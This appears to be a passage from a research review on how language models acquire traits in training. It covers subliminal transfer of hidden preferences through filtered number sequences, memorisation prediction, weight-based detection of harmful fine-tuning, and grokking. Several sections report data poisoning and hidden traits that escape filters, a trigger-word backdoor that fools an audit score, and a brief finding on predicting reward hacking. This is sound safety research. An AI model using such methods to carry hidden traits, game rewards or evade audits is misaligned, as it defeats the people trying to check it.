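Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so a small step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. The product is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on its answers to those prompts.

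Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its preference for owls is a, and its output on a number prompt is a + b. Training the teacher on owls raises its a by 1, which also raises its output on the number prompt by 1. For the student, J is (1, 1), so one step towards the teacher's output with η = 0.1 raises both weights by 0.1. The student's preference for owls therefore rises slightly, although it was trained only to match a number. If another model computed b − a on the number prompt, training it to raise that output would increase b and reduce a, so its preference for owls would fall.

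The theorem only partly explains the experiments. It covers one small step towards the teacher's exact outputs, whereas real students take many steps on sampled text. The product with Δ describes the teacher's change as a whole, so an individual trait could still weaken. The theorem also doesn't cover a teacher that gets its preference from a system prompt, because the prompt doesn't change the weights and Δ is therefore zero.

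The theorem also does not establish that a shared starting point is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that one is necessary. On this view, the student can recover the teacher's bias only if both networks contain the same structures linking that bias to small shifts in their output. Two networks would have to start out very similar to develop the same structures, unless training on similar data produces them anyway.

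### Transfer between different models

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues tested what a teacher and student need to have in common for a trait to pass between them. They used versions of Pythia-160M and of DataDecide's 1B models, which have the OLMo architecture. These are base models, so the team measured the probability of an animal's name after phrases like "My favorite animal is the". They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, had them write number sequences, and fine-tuned students on the filtered sequences. They trained control students on numbers from the same base model without the preference.

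| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights, but not corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
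| OLMo: corpus, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The last column includes only students that scored higher than every control student for the same pair of base models and the same animal, whatever the control's training settings. Tang and colleagues selected students this way because transfer might work only under certain settings, and an average over all of them could hide it. They found that transfer does occur between different models. Among Pythia pairs that shared neither starting weights nor data order, 5,010 students passed this test. When the researchers randomly shuffled the labels of treated and control students, the number exceeded 586 only 5% of the time.

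Because of the selection, the medians understate the difference between the conditions. The median of 35.3 points for the same Pythia model covers nearly all the students, while the median of 0.8 points for pairs that shared neither property covers only the most successful fifth. The typical student in those pairs did not beat the controls.

The theorem's condition corresponds to the "same model" rows, where the student is a copy of the teacher's base. Two Pythia models that start pretraining with the same random weights end it with very different ones. Sharing starting weights still made transfer stronger in Pythia, but it made no detectable difference in OLMo. Even when the Pythia-160M run was repeated with the same starting weights and data order, preferences transferred between the repeat and the original only about as strongly as between models with different data orders.

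The study also found that three PolyPythias models are labelled as having different starting weights from Pythia-160M but match it exactly at step 1, apparently because something reset them. Tang and colleagues had to train replacements, and earlier comparisons that relied on the published labels may need to be rechecked.

Most of this evidence comes from very small models and from tests of preferences for particular animals. The largest gains between different Pythia models often came after long fine-tuning that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text, though the OLMo students hardly got worse at this.

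Transfer between models was more consistent in another set of experiments that gave the student more information. The student continued ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, some with billions of weights. The text contained no animal names, but the teacher's probabilities included one for "bear" at every position. When the teacher supplied probabilities for only its ten most likely tokens, excluding animal names sharply reduced transfer, and almost none remained from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. Much of this transfer may therefore be ordinary learning from a signal that filtering the text cannot remove.

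### Passing on a trait and acquiring one

A model's ability to transmit a trait develops at a different time from its ability to acquire one. Tang and colleagues first used the same pretraining checkpoint for both teacher and student. Trait transfer through generated numbers stayed weak for much of pretraining and then rose sharply, at a time that varied between runs. Teachers made from early checkpoints already chose the target animal almost every time, so weak teacher preferences did not cause the weak early transfer.

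To separate the two roles, the researchers paired teachers and students from 13 checkpoints between steps 75,000 and 143,000, in every combination. A simple formula described the results well:

transfer ≈ teacher's strength × student's strength

With a correction for checkpoints close together in training, the fit accounted for 90% to 97% of the variation among held-out pairs. Suppose checkpoint A has a strength of 0.8 as a teacher and 0.1 as a student, and checkpoint B has 0.5 as a teacher and 0.6 as a student.

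| Teacher → student | Predicted transfer |
|---|---|
| A → A | 0.08 |
| A → B | 0.48 |
| B → A | 0.05 |
| B → B | 0.30 |

A's data have a large effect on B but would seem nearly harmless if tested only on A itself. Pythia-160M's checkpoint at step 85,000 behaved somewhat like A. It learned little from any teacher, and the numbers it generated gave later checkpoints a stronger preference than they gave the checkpoint itself. The formula may also explain why transfer between two different models can be strong in one direction and weak in the other.

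The abilities to transmit and acquire a preference both appeared much earlier when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its numbers, so the point at which a model becomes susceptible depends on the kind of distillation. Models became able to transmit a preference for bears between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and to acquire it between steps 2,000 and 4,000. A student made from the step-2,000 checkpoint learned almost nothing, even from teachers from late checkpoints with stronger preferences.

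### Ten generations of students

Models are now often trained on the output of models that were themselves trained on model output. In September 2026, Vo and colleagues tested whether a hidden trait survives such a chain. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and had it write number sequences. They kept only answers made of digits, spaces and punctuation, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. That copy then wrote the numbers for the next, and the chain continued for ten generations. Because every copy started from the original weights, the trait had to pass through the numbers each time.

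The researchers ran three chains and asked each model 20 questions about animals, three times each. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, while the first teachers mentioned them in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation of students and to 21.1% in the tenth. After the first generation, it fell on average by about a tenth of its previous value per generation. The losses became smaller along the chain, but ten generations are too few to show whether the trait would eventually disappear.

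These rates are probably higher than a typical chain would produce, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three chains for their teachers' high pass rates. The share of number answers that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% across eight teachers that differed only in their seed, although all eight mentioned owls in every answer. In another chain, the teacher wrote mostly text, so very few answers passed, and its students did not acquire the trait.

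When the researchers removed Qwen's default system prompt, which had been present throughout training, the tenth-generation students no longer mentioned owls in any of their 180 answers across the three chains. To see whether the trait was still there, the researchers measured how far each student's internal activity had shifted from the original model's in the direction that owl training had shifted the teachers'. For each chain, they took this direction from the other two chains' teachers. The shift was positive on all 20 questions and more than a quarter as large as the teachers' own. In a control chain that never had the trait, it was close to zero.

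To test whether the shift in activity could affect behaviour, the researchers added the tenth-generation students' average shift to the original model. The model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, even without the system prompt. The students evidently still carried something that could produce the behaviour, but showed it only in the setting they had trained in.

Nief and colleagues found the same dependence after one generation. Students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt from their training, but only 12.9% without it, close to the original model's 8.9%. In students with other favourite animals, applying the fine-tuning changes only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the effect. A test with a different system prompt can therefore miss an inherited trait. Nobody has shown whether a model that doesn't express the trait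 in any setting could still pass it on.

### A distilled steering direction

Researchers disagree about how generated numbers pass a preference from teacher to student. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. They calculated the teacher's vector as the average difference between the teacher's internal activity with and without the system prompt about loving an animal.

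Blank and colleagues then altered the teacher while it wrote the numbers. When they removed the vector but kept the prompt, the students acquired almost none of the preference, but they did acquire it when the vector was added without the prompt. Fine-tuning shifted the students' activity in a direction that closely matched the vector, and reversing this shift removed more than half of the trait. These interventions are strong evidence that the vector matters, although Blank and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain the whole effect.

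The theory explains why only some animals transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested in Qwen, adding the teacher's vector never made the model name the animal, and no student picked up a preference for any of the four. Students of teachers steered with random vectors learned those vectors too, but showed no recognisable new trait. The theory also explains why transfer between models is weak, since models represent the same concept differently. Steering OLMo towards a trait made it worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same trait.

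Tang and colleagues found less support for the theory when they compared 102 Pythia teachers that all preferred dogs. Transfer could be predicted from how strongly a teacher's vector could steer the student, but the strength of the teacher's preference alone explained 73.8% of the variation, and the vector added only 0.3 percentage points. The vector is therefore of little extra use for predicting which of several similar teachers will pass on a trait. This doesn't refute the theory, because a teacher with a stronger preference should also have a stronger vector.

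### An artefact of low-rank fine-tuning

Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to LoRA, the fine-tuning method that Itzhak and colleagues also used. LoRA corrects each large table of weights, W, with the product of two narrow tables, B and A:

W + (α/r)BA

The rank r is the width of the narrow tables, and α sets the size of the correction. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

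In Qwen, a preference for cats passed to students best at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves passed best at rank 64. Lower and higher ranks worked less well, and full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, removed the effect. Nief and colleagues suggest that a student could memorise how often the teacher writes each number, but that at some ranks it instead learns the teacher's preference, which happens to produce similar numbers.

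Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer when they fully fine-tuned three models, or when they replaced the Adam optimiser with plain gradient descent. They interpret these results differently, as a sign that these methods do not install the steering vector strongly enough. With plain gradient descent, a few weights with very large gradients dominate the updates and drown out a weak but consistent signal.

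Neither LoRA nor Adam is strictly necessary for transfer. Tang and colleagues transferred preferences to Pythia-160M with LoRA and plain gradient descent, but needed a step size several hundred times larger than Adam's. Full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent also transferred a preference for dogs and, more weakly, one for lions, whereas full fine-tuning with a version of Adam failed at all eight step sizes they tried. The successful runs with plain gradient descent made the students much worse at predicting ordinary text. Their loss rose by roughly 1 to 4, and a rise of 1 means that the model typically gives the correct token only about 37% of its former probability. Tang and colleagues also cite work in which full fine-tuning transferred a trait with far more data. LoRA therefore makes the effect much easier to produce, but calling the effect an artefact of LoRA is too strong.

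### Number frequencies

Tang and colleagues tested whether the teacher's preference might be encoded just in how often it writes each number. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's 10,000 answers. They then took sequences from the unbiased base model and replaced every number with a random draw from the teacher's frequencies. The new sequences contained no information about the order of the teacher's numbers or the prompts that produced them.

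In Pythia, these artificial sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer, depending on the animal and the model, but in OLMo they produced only 5% to 36%. Transfer also depended on the particular numbers. When the researchers reassigned the same frequencies among numbers with the same digit count, transfer fell close to control levels in five of six tests.

In earlier experiments with GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, by contrast, shuffling a teacher's numbers across its answers sharply reduced transfer, although it left the frequencies the same. The Pythia results may differ partly because the teachers' answers were so short. Fine-tuning had taught these teachers to stop early, and the ones in the frequency experiment averaged little more than one number per answer. Such short answers contain almost no order for shuffling to disrupt, so the high figures for Pythia may not apply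 to teachers that write long sequences.

The three explanations conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because all three could be true of the same student. The signal could sit in skewed number frequencies in the data, the student could learn a steering vector from that signal, and LoRA could make the learning easier.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared two measures in twelve experiments with Qwen2.5, correlating each with how much a teacher's data raised the probability of each of 30 traits. The similarity between two traits' effects on output frequencies had correlations of 0.28 to 0.72. The effect of the teacher's steering vector correlated more strongly in all twelve experiments, at 0.35 to 0.81, but this measure has an advantage because it already uses the model's answers to the questions that test for the trait.

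### Finding the source of a hidden trait

A trait hidden in number sequences can be recovered from them, even though a word search cannot find it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, looked for the system prompt that would make a set of number sequences most predictable. In theory, no prompt predicts the data better than the teacher's own. Their method trains an artificial prompt made of arbitrary numerical values, then asks the model to put it into words and keeps the wording that best predicts the data. On data from four Qwen teachers, each prompted to love a particular animal, the method named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, while seven other prompt-search methods never did.

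The method also recovered the animal from teachers' numbers that had given Llama students hardly any preference under the usual fine-tuning. When Hu and colleagues added 16 random tokens or emojis to the student's system prompt during training and testing, the Llama students began to show the preference. Training only the table that converts tokens into the network's internal numbers had a similar effect. The students had therefore failed to acquire the preference because of how they learned, not because the data lacked the information. A dataset that seems harmless with one student may still affect another.

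A student may acquire a different preference from its teacher's. Zhao and Zhong found that a teacher that prefers emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 cases, another trait in the same category gained more than the teacher's own. Testing the student only for the teacher's exact preference could therefore miss the connection between the two models.

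It can also be unclear what the student has inherited. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student of an owl-loving teacher might acquire the preference for owls or only the concept of owls, and that the usual experiments cannot distinguish the two. Blank and colleagues mention, however, that a student with a preference for cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal, as one would expect if the preference were real.

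A model may pass on a trait without writing any of the training data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained student models by reinforcement learning on the students' own answers. A judge model with a hidden trait only scored those answers. The part of the scores due to the trait was 10 to 100 times smaller than the part unrelated to it, but Kim and Choi report that the trait could still reach the student. A complete record of a model's lineage therefore has to include the models that scored its answers.

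## Testing the explanation by prediction and against the mechanism

Researchers usually build a historical explanation after they have seen the behaviour, so it can fit every known fact and still be wrong. It becomes more credible if it predicts something that wasn't used to build it, such as behaviour in a new run or later in the same run. It should also agree with what the network computes, as far as that is known.

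### Predicting behaviour in other runs

*Copying Before Suppression* includes a small test of this kind, on the temporary dip in accuracy as models learn to choose between two names. If repetition of the wrong name causes the dip, other runs should show it too, and removing the repetition should make it shallower. Both happened in nine versions of Pythia-160M with different seeds, data orders or starting weights. The lowest accuracy averaged 27.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing the second mention of the repeated name with a new name raised the odds of the right answer in every run, typically by a factor of about 2.9. The runs still differed considerably, with lowest accuracies of 14.7% in one and 36.3% in another. The test did not examine whether the same attention heads were responsible.

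Tests on new cases are rare. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that nearly all claims of early warning from a model's internals are retrospective, because researchers found the signal after training and then looked for it in saved checkpoints. The review also describes some forecasts. Fine-tuning small models on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than usual, and the size of this shift can predict whether the ability will emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. In another study, measurements taken during reinforcement learning predicted later reward hacking. Given one case that led to hacking and one that did not, the prediction ranked the first as more likely to do so 82% of the time.

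### Forecasting what a model will memorise

Language models sometimes reproduce training text word for word, which is a problem if the text contains private information. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) asked whether developers could predict, before paying to train a large model, which passages it would memorise. It counted a passage as memorised if the model, given the first 32 tokens and always choosing the most likely next token, produced the following 32 exactly.

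"Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models" tries to predict which passages Pythia 12B will memorise, using smaller finished Pythia models and the 12B model's own earlier checkpoints. Precision is the share of passages memorised by the predictor that the finished 12B model also memorised. Recall is the share of passages memorised by the finished 12B model that the predictor also memorised. Recall matters more here because a missed passage may lead to an expensive model that leaks private data, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run.

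The table compares the predictors by cost, using the standard estimate that training compute is about 6 × weights × tokens.

| Predictor | Share of the 12B model's compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 70M model | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| Finished 1.4B model | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 12B checkpoint | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| Finished 2.8B model | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| 12B checkpoint | 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 |
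| Finished 6.9B model | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12B checkpoint | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12B checkpoint | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

If the 12B model memorises 1,000 passages, the 1.4B model flags about 598, of which 554 are right, and misses the other 446. A small model can therefore identify passages at risk, but it can't rule out memorisation of the rest. Smaller, fully trained models had better recall than 12B checkpoints that took similar compute to train. An early draft of the study reported much higher recall for checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code. Biderman and colleagues' 2026 position paper still describes checkpoints as the better predictors, but the corrected figures do not support this at equal compute.

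A checkpoint also gives no information about text that training has not reached yet. The 2023 study suggested moving sensitive passages to the start of training, because earlier work on Pythia had found that a passage's position did not affect whether the model memorised it. According to the position paper, later studies with better methods found that models are more likely to memorise text from late in training. Moving a passage earlier to test it may therefore change whether the model memorises it. Removing text can also have side effects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites an experiment in which deleting some people's personal information could increase memorisation of the personal information that remained.

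Memorisation is hard to predict partly because it has several causes. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) divides memorised passages into three groups: those with more than five copies in the corpus, such as software licences; those that follow a simple pattern, such as a list of increasing numbers; and the rest, which are rare. Fitting a separate statistical model to each group gave better predictions overall than fitting one model to everything, but precision was low for rare passages. Rare passages matter most for privacy, and their share of memorised passages rose from 4.49% in the 70M model to 11.34% in the 12B model. The predictions also used the probability that a trained model gave to each passage, so they could not have been made before training.

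Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, made predictions from much earlier checkpoints. They simulated a training step at each checkpoint and measured how each part of the update affected the loss on a passage:

change in loss = −(sensitivity of the loss) × (size of the update) × (alignment)

Alignment is 1 if the update moves the weights in the direction that lowers the passage's loss fastest, and −1 if it moves them the opposite way. Memorised passages with many copies were strongly aligned with their own updates, but updates from other text tended to undo what the model had learned about them. This may explain why the model has to see them often. Updates from other text did little to undo what the model had learned about rare memorised passages.

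These measurements and the passage's loss together identified memorised passages in Pythia-1B with 90.6% accuracy when taken from the checkpoint at step 10,000, about 7% of the way through training. The loss alone gave 84.4%. In the 6.9B model, accuracy was 88.3% with the measurements and 77.3% with the loss alone. But the test used only 128 passages per model, half of them memorised. If a model memorised one passage in 100, a classifier with 90.6% accuracy on both memorised and unmemorised passages would wrongly flag about ten passages for every one it flagged correctly. Eichin and colleagues call their predictor a proof of concept and think it takes too much computation to run on a whole corpus.

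The correct answers are somewhat unstable, because a single different token can change whether a passage counts as memorised. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10 to 20% of the sampled passages that the 2023 study had listed as memorised, probably because of small numerical differences in hardware and software.

Chance differences between training runs may also limit prediction. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers removed memorised passages from the training data and repeated pretraining. The number of removed passages that the new models could still complete was fairly stable across runs, but the passages themselves did not overlap very much. It may therefore be easier to predict from a training recipe how many passages a model will reproduce than which ones.

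Forecasting is easier in fine-tuning, where the dataset is smaller. *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification* (2024) reports accurate predictions after 20 to 40% of one pass through the data, using 1/150 of the computation needed to measure memorisation directly. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that models often reproduce fragments of a passage before they can reproduce all of it. For pretraining, the position paper still lists predicting which individual passages a model will memorise as an open problem.

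### Reading harmful fine-tuning from the weights

An investigator who has only the finished model can try to read part of its history from the weights and use that to predict its behaviour. Bao, Zhang and colleagues tried this in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (October 2026) for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that teaches a model to comply with harmful requests. Each "update" in the title is the total difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the trusted model it started from, rather than a single training step.

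The method needs reference models fine-tuned from the same starting weights. Some learn to comply with harmful requests, some learn to refuse them and some learn ordinary tasks. Bao and colleagues average the weight changes in each group, and combine the refusal and ordinary averages equally into one harmless average. They then find the values of a and b, neither of them negative, that best fit the suspect model:

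weight change ≈ a × harmful average + b × harmless average

score = a / (a + b)

If a is 0.3 and b is 0.6, the score is 0.33. A higher score should mean that a larger share of the training examples were harmful, but a score of 0.33 does not mean that a third of them were.

The score rose with the share of harmful examples in all four model families tested, each with 190 fine-tuned models. The rank correlation was at least 0.986. Scores were much lower when the researchers kept the harmful prompts but replaced the answers with refusals, so the score reflects what the model learned to do with such prompts, not just exposure to them. A model trained on data with 5% harmful examples scored above an ordinary one 99.5% of the time. With 1% harmful examples, the figure was 71.8%, where chance is 50%.

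To see whether the score also predicted behaviour, the researchers attacked 300 fine-tuned models with adversarial prompts and recorded how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model family | Correlation between score and attack success | After controlling for type and stage of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.931 | 0.52 |
| Qwen | 0.887 | 0.31 |
| OLMo | 0.854 | 0.30 |
| Mistral | 0.716 | −0.18 |

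Much of the correlation in the middle column comes from differences between types of fine-tuning, since models trained to comply give in more often than models trained to refuse. Within individual training runs, the median correlation was 0.52, and 14 of the 60 runs showed no positive correlation. The score is therefore a good guide to the kind of fine-tuning a model received, but only a modest one to how its behaviour changed during training.

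The score also fails on kinds of fine-tuning that the references don't include. Bao and colleagues trained models to give toxic answers whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger word. With enough poisoned data, the trigger worked at least 99.7% of the time. The original score ranked these models above clean ones only 23% of the time, which is worse than chance. Adding 24 similar models to the references for each family raised this to 72%. An auditor who has not thought of a particular attack could easily conclude that a model trained with it was safe.

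### The case for the mechanism

Researchers can learn from a model's training history that a body of text or a reward changed it without learning what the model now computes. For example, they may know that its refusals came from preference training but not whether it recognises harm or reacts to certain words. Claims about mechanisms are also easier to test. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) point out in *Mechanistic?* that researchers can intervene on a neural network in ways that they cannot on a human brain. Researchers can change a quantity inside the network and see whether the output changes as expected, without training anything, whereas testing a historical claim often takes a new training run.

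Similar training histories can also produce different computations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for the same arithmetic task. In the jailbreak study, even repeating a run from the same seed produced models with different weaknesses.

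The difference matters most for unfamiliar inputs. For example, the bracket models' past accuracy could not show which rule they would apply to new rows, but their attention patterns gave a good indication. How a particular model will act in a new situation depends on its present weights, and its history is at best indirect evidence about those.

### What accuracy missed in grokking

A history based only on behaviour can also date a change wrongly. For example, small networks can be trained on some of the sums in modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock, so that with 113 numbers, 100 + 20 gives 7. The networks quickly memorise the sums they are trained on but fail on the others. Much later, their accuracy on unseen sums rises sharply, which is known as grokking.

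Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that such networks learn. The network treats each number as an angle around a circle. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network combines the inputs a and b with identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and gives each possible answer c a score based on

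cos(w(a + b − c))

This score equals 1 for the right answer. With a single value of k, some wrong answer always scores 0.998, but which wrong answers come this close depends on k. Adding the scores for several values of k therefore makes the right answer stand out. Removing the relevant frequencies confirmed that the network used this method.

Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present in earlier checkpoints. In one test, they removed everything else and measured how well the network added. In another, they removed only the algorithm and measured how much worse the network did on sums it was trained on. These progress measures showed three phases of training. At first the network memorised the training sums. It then gradually built the algorithm, but its accuracy on new sums stayed poor because the memorised answers interfered. Finally it lost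 the memorised answers, and its accuracy on new sums jumped.

A researcher with only the accuracy curve would have concluded that the network gained the ability at the jump in accuracy and looked for the cause there, although the network had built most of the algorithm earlier. This is the strongest evidence that explaining a model from its training history can require studying its mechanism. Researchers who study the mechanism also need the history, because the finished network has discarded most of its memorised answers and only the checkpoints show that it began by memorising.

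The two together can also lead to new predictions. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, other researchers explained grokking as competition between a memorising and a generalising solution under a penalty on large weights. They used this explanation to correctly predict "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise returns to memorising if training continues on a much smaller dataset.

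A serious limitation of progress measures is that researchers must already know the mechanism they are looking for. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use a dense mixture of frequencies that nobody could interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to using the wrong mathematical tool. Multiplication becomes addition of exponents if each number is written as a power of a suitable base. With remainders after division by 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When analysed in terms of these exponents, the networks use a few frequencies, much like networks that learned addition. A progress measure based on the earlier analysis would have tracked the wrong quantity.

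The result may not carry over to large language models either. Grokking experiments train models on small datasets repeated many times, and according to the review, no known study shows that their quantitative findings apply to pretraining.

### Whether a mechanism carries over to other models

Supporters of historical explanation respond to the case for mechanisms by arguing that a detailed description of one network may apply only to that network. The position paper's example is the claim that "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects". If a different neuron does this in the next training run, the claim describes an accident of one run.

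In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges and colleagues (2024) tested how stable such descriptions are. They followed circuits, the groups of components that together perform a task, through training and across model sizes. When the task was to choose between two names, the algorithm often stayed the same while the components carrying it out changed. Components usually became stable once the ability had appeared, particularly in larger models, but some circuits changed considerably even late in training. Larger models also used more components for the same task. Tigges and colleagues conclude that circuits in small, fully trained models can be informative about larger models and longer training runs.

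That supports mechanisms described as algorithms much more than those described as lists of parts. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* similarly argues that a single abstract algorithm covers networks that used very different numbers of frequencies in earlier studies. One kind of network used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 for 113 numbers, while transformers used only three to eight.

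However, a more abstract description doesn't always solve the problem. The position paper cites cases in which networks use different general methods and so behave differently on unusual inputs. The tools are also unstable, because sparse autoencoders trained on the same network can find different features when their starting weights differ. They also find plausible features in untrained networks. Repeating an analysis on the untrained network is therefore a useful check, and it requires only the network's starting weights from the training record.

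### Comparing features before and after fine-tuning

Comparing a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning combines the two approaches, because it looks for the part of the mechanism that a known event changed. Researchers give both versions the same text and record the activity in each. If v is a direction of length 1 that represents a trait, the shift in that trait is

v · (activity after − activity before)

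*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes such directions, called persona vectors, for traits like flattery, malice and a tendency to make things up. The method finds a direction automatically from a written description of the trait. Movement along it during fine-tuning correlated strongly with changes in the model's behaviour, including unintended ones. Measuring the training examples along the same direction before fine-tuning identified datasets and individual examples likely to produce the trait. Steering the model along this direction during fine-tuning limited how much of the trait it acquired.

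This connects the data, the internal change and the later behaviour, and researchers can test each link separately. But the comparison can only detect traits that someone thought to describe, so a model could change in an important way that none of the chosen directions would reveal.

Eichin and colleagues used a training record to find the weights behind memorisation. Ranking weights by their contribution during training mostly picked out the input embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers. But setting those weights to zero damaged predictions on other text as much as it damaged memorisation. When the researchers excluded the embeddings, setting a tiny share of the remaining weights to zero in the finished model removed nearly all the memorised passages in the sample, even when the ranking used only information from the first 2,000 steps. With the smaller sets of weights, loss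 on the comparison passages changed by less than 0.1. The training record helped narrow down the candidates, but the researchers had to intervene on the finished model to identify which weights mattered.

### Choosing between history and mechanism

| Question | Evidence needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| When did the ability develop? | Both | Only checkpoints can date it, but behaviour may change long after the mechanism starts to form. |
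| Which data or reward produced the behaviour? | History | The finished network does not show what would have happened under different training. |
| Did the behaviour come from an older model? | History | Unrelated networks can learn the same mechanism, so a match does not prove descent. |
| Will another run of the recipe produce it? | History, from several seeds | One network's mechanism does not show how much runs vary. |
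| How will this model handle unfamiliar inputs? | Mechanism | Different internal rules can fit the same training data and past behaviour. |
| Which weights should a developer change to remove the behaviour from this model? | Mechanism | The weights that changed most in training may not be the ones responsible. |
| Is a structure useful or left over from earlier training? | Both | Disabling it tests its present role, while changing the training tests whether the network needed it to learn, as with class-selective neurons. |
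| Will the behaviour survive further training? | Both | Models that behave alike can diverge later. Their histories may reveal the risk, and the mechanism could explain it. |
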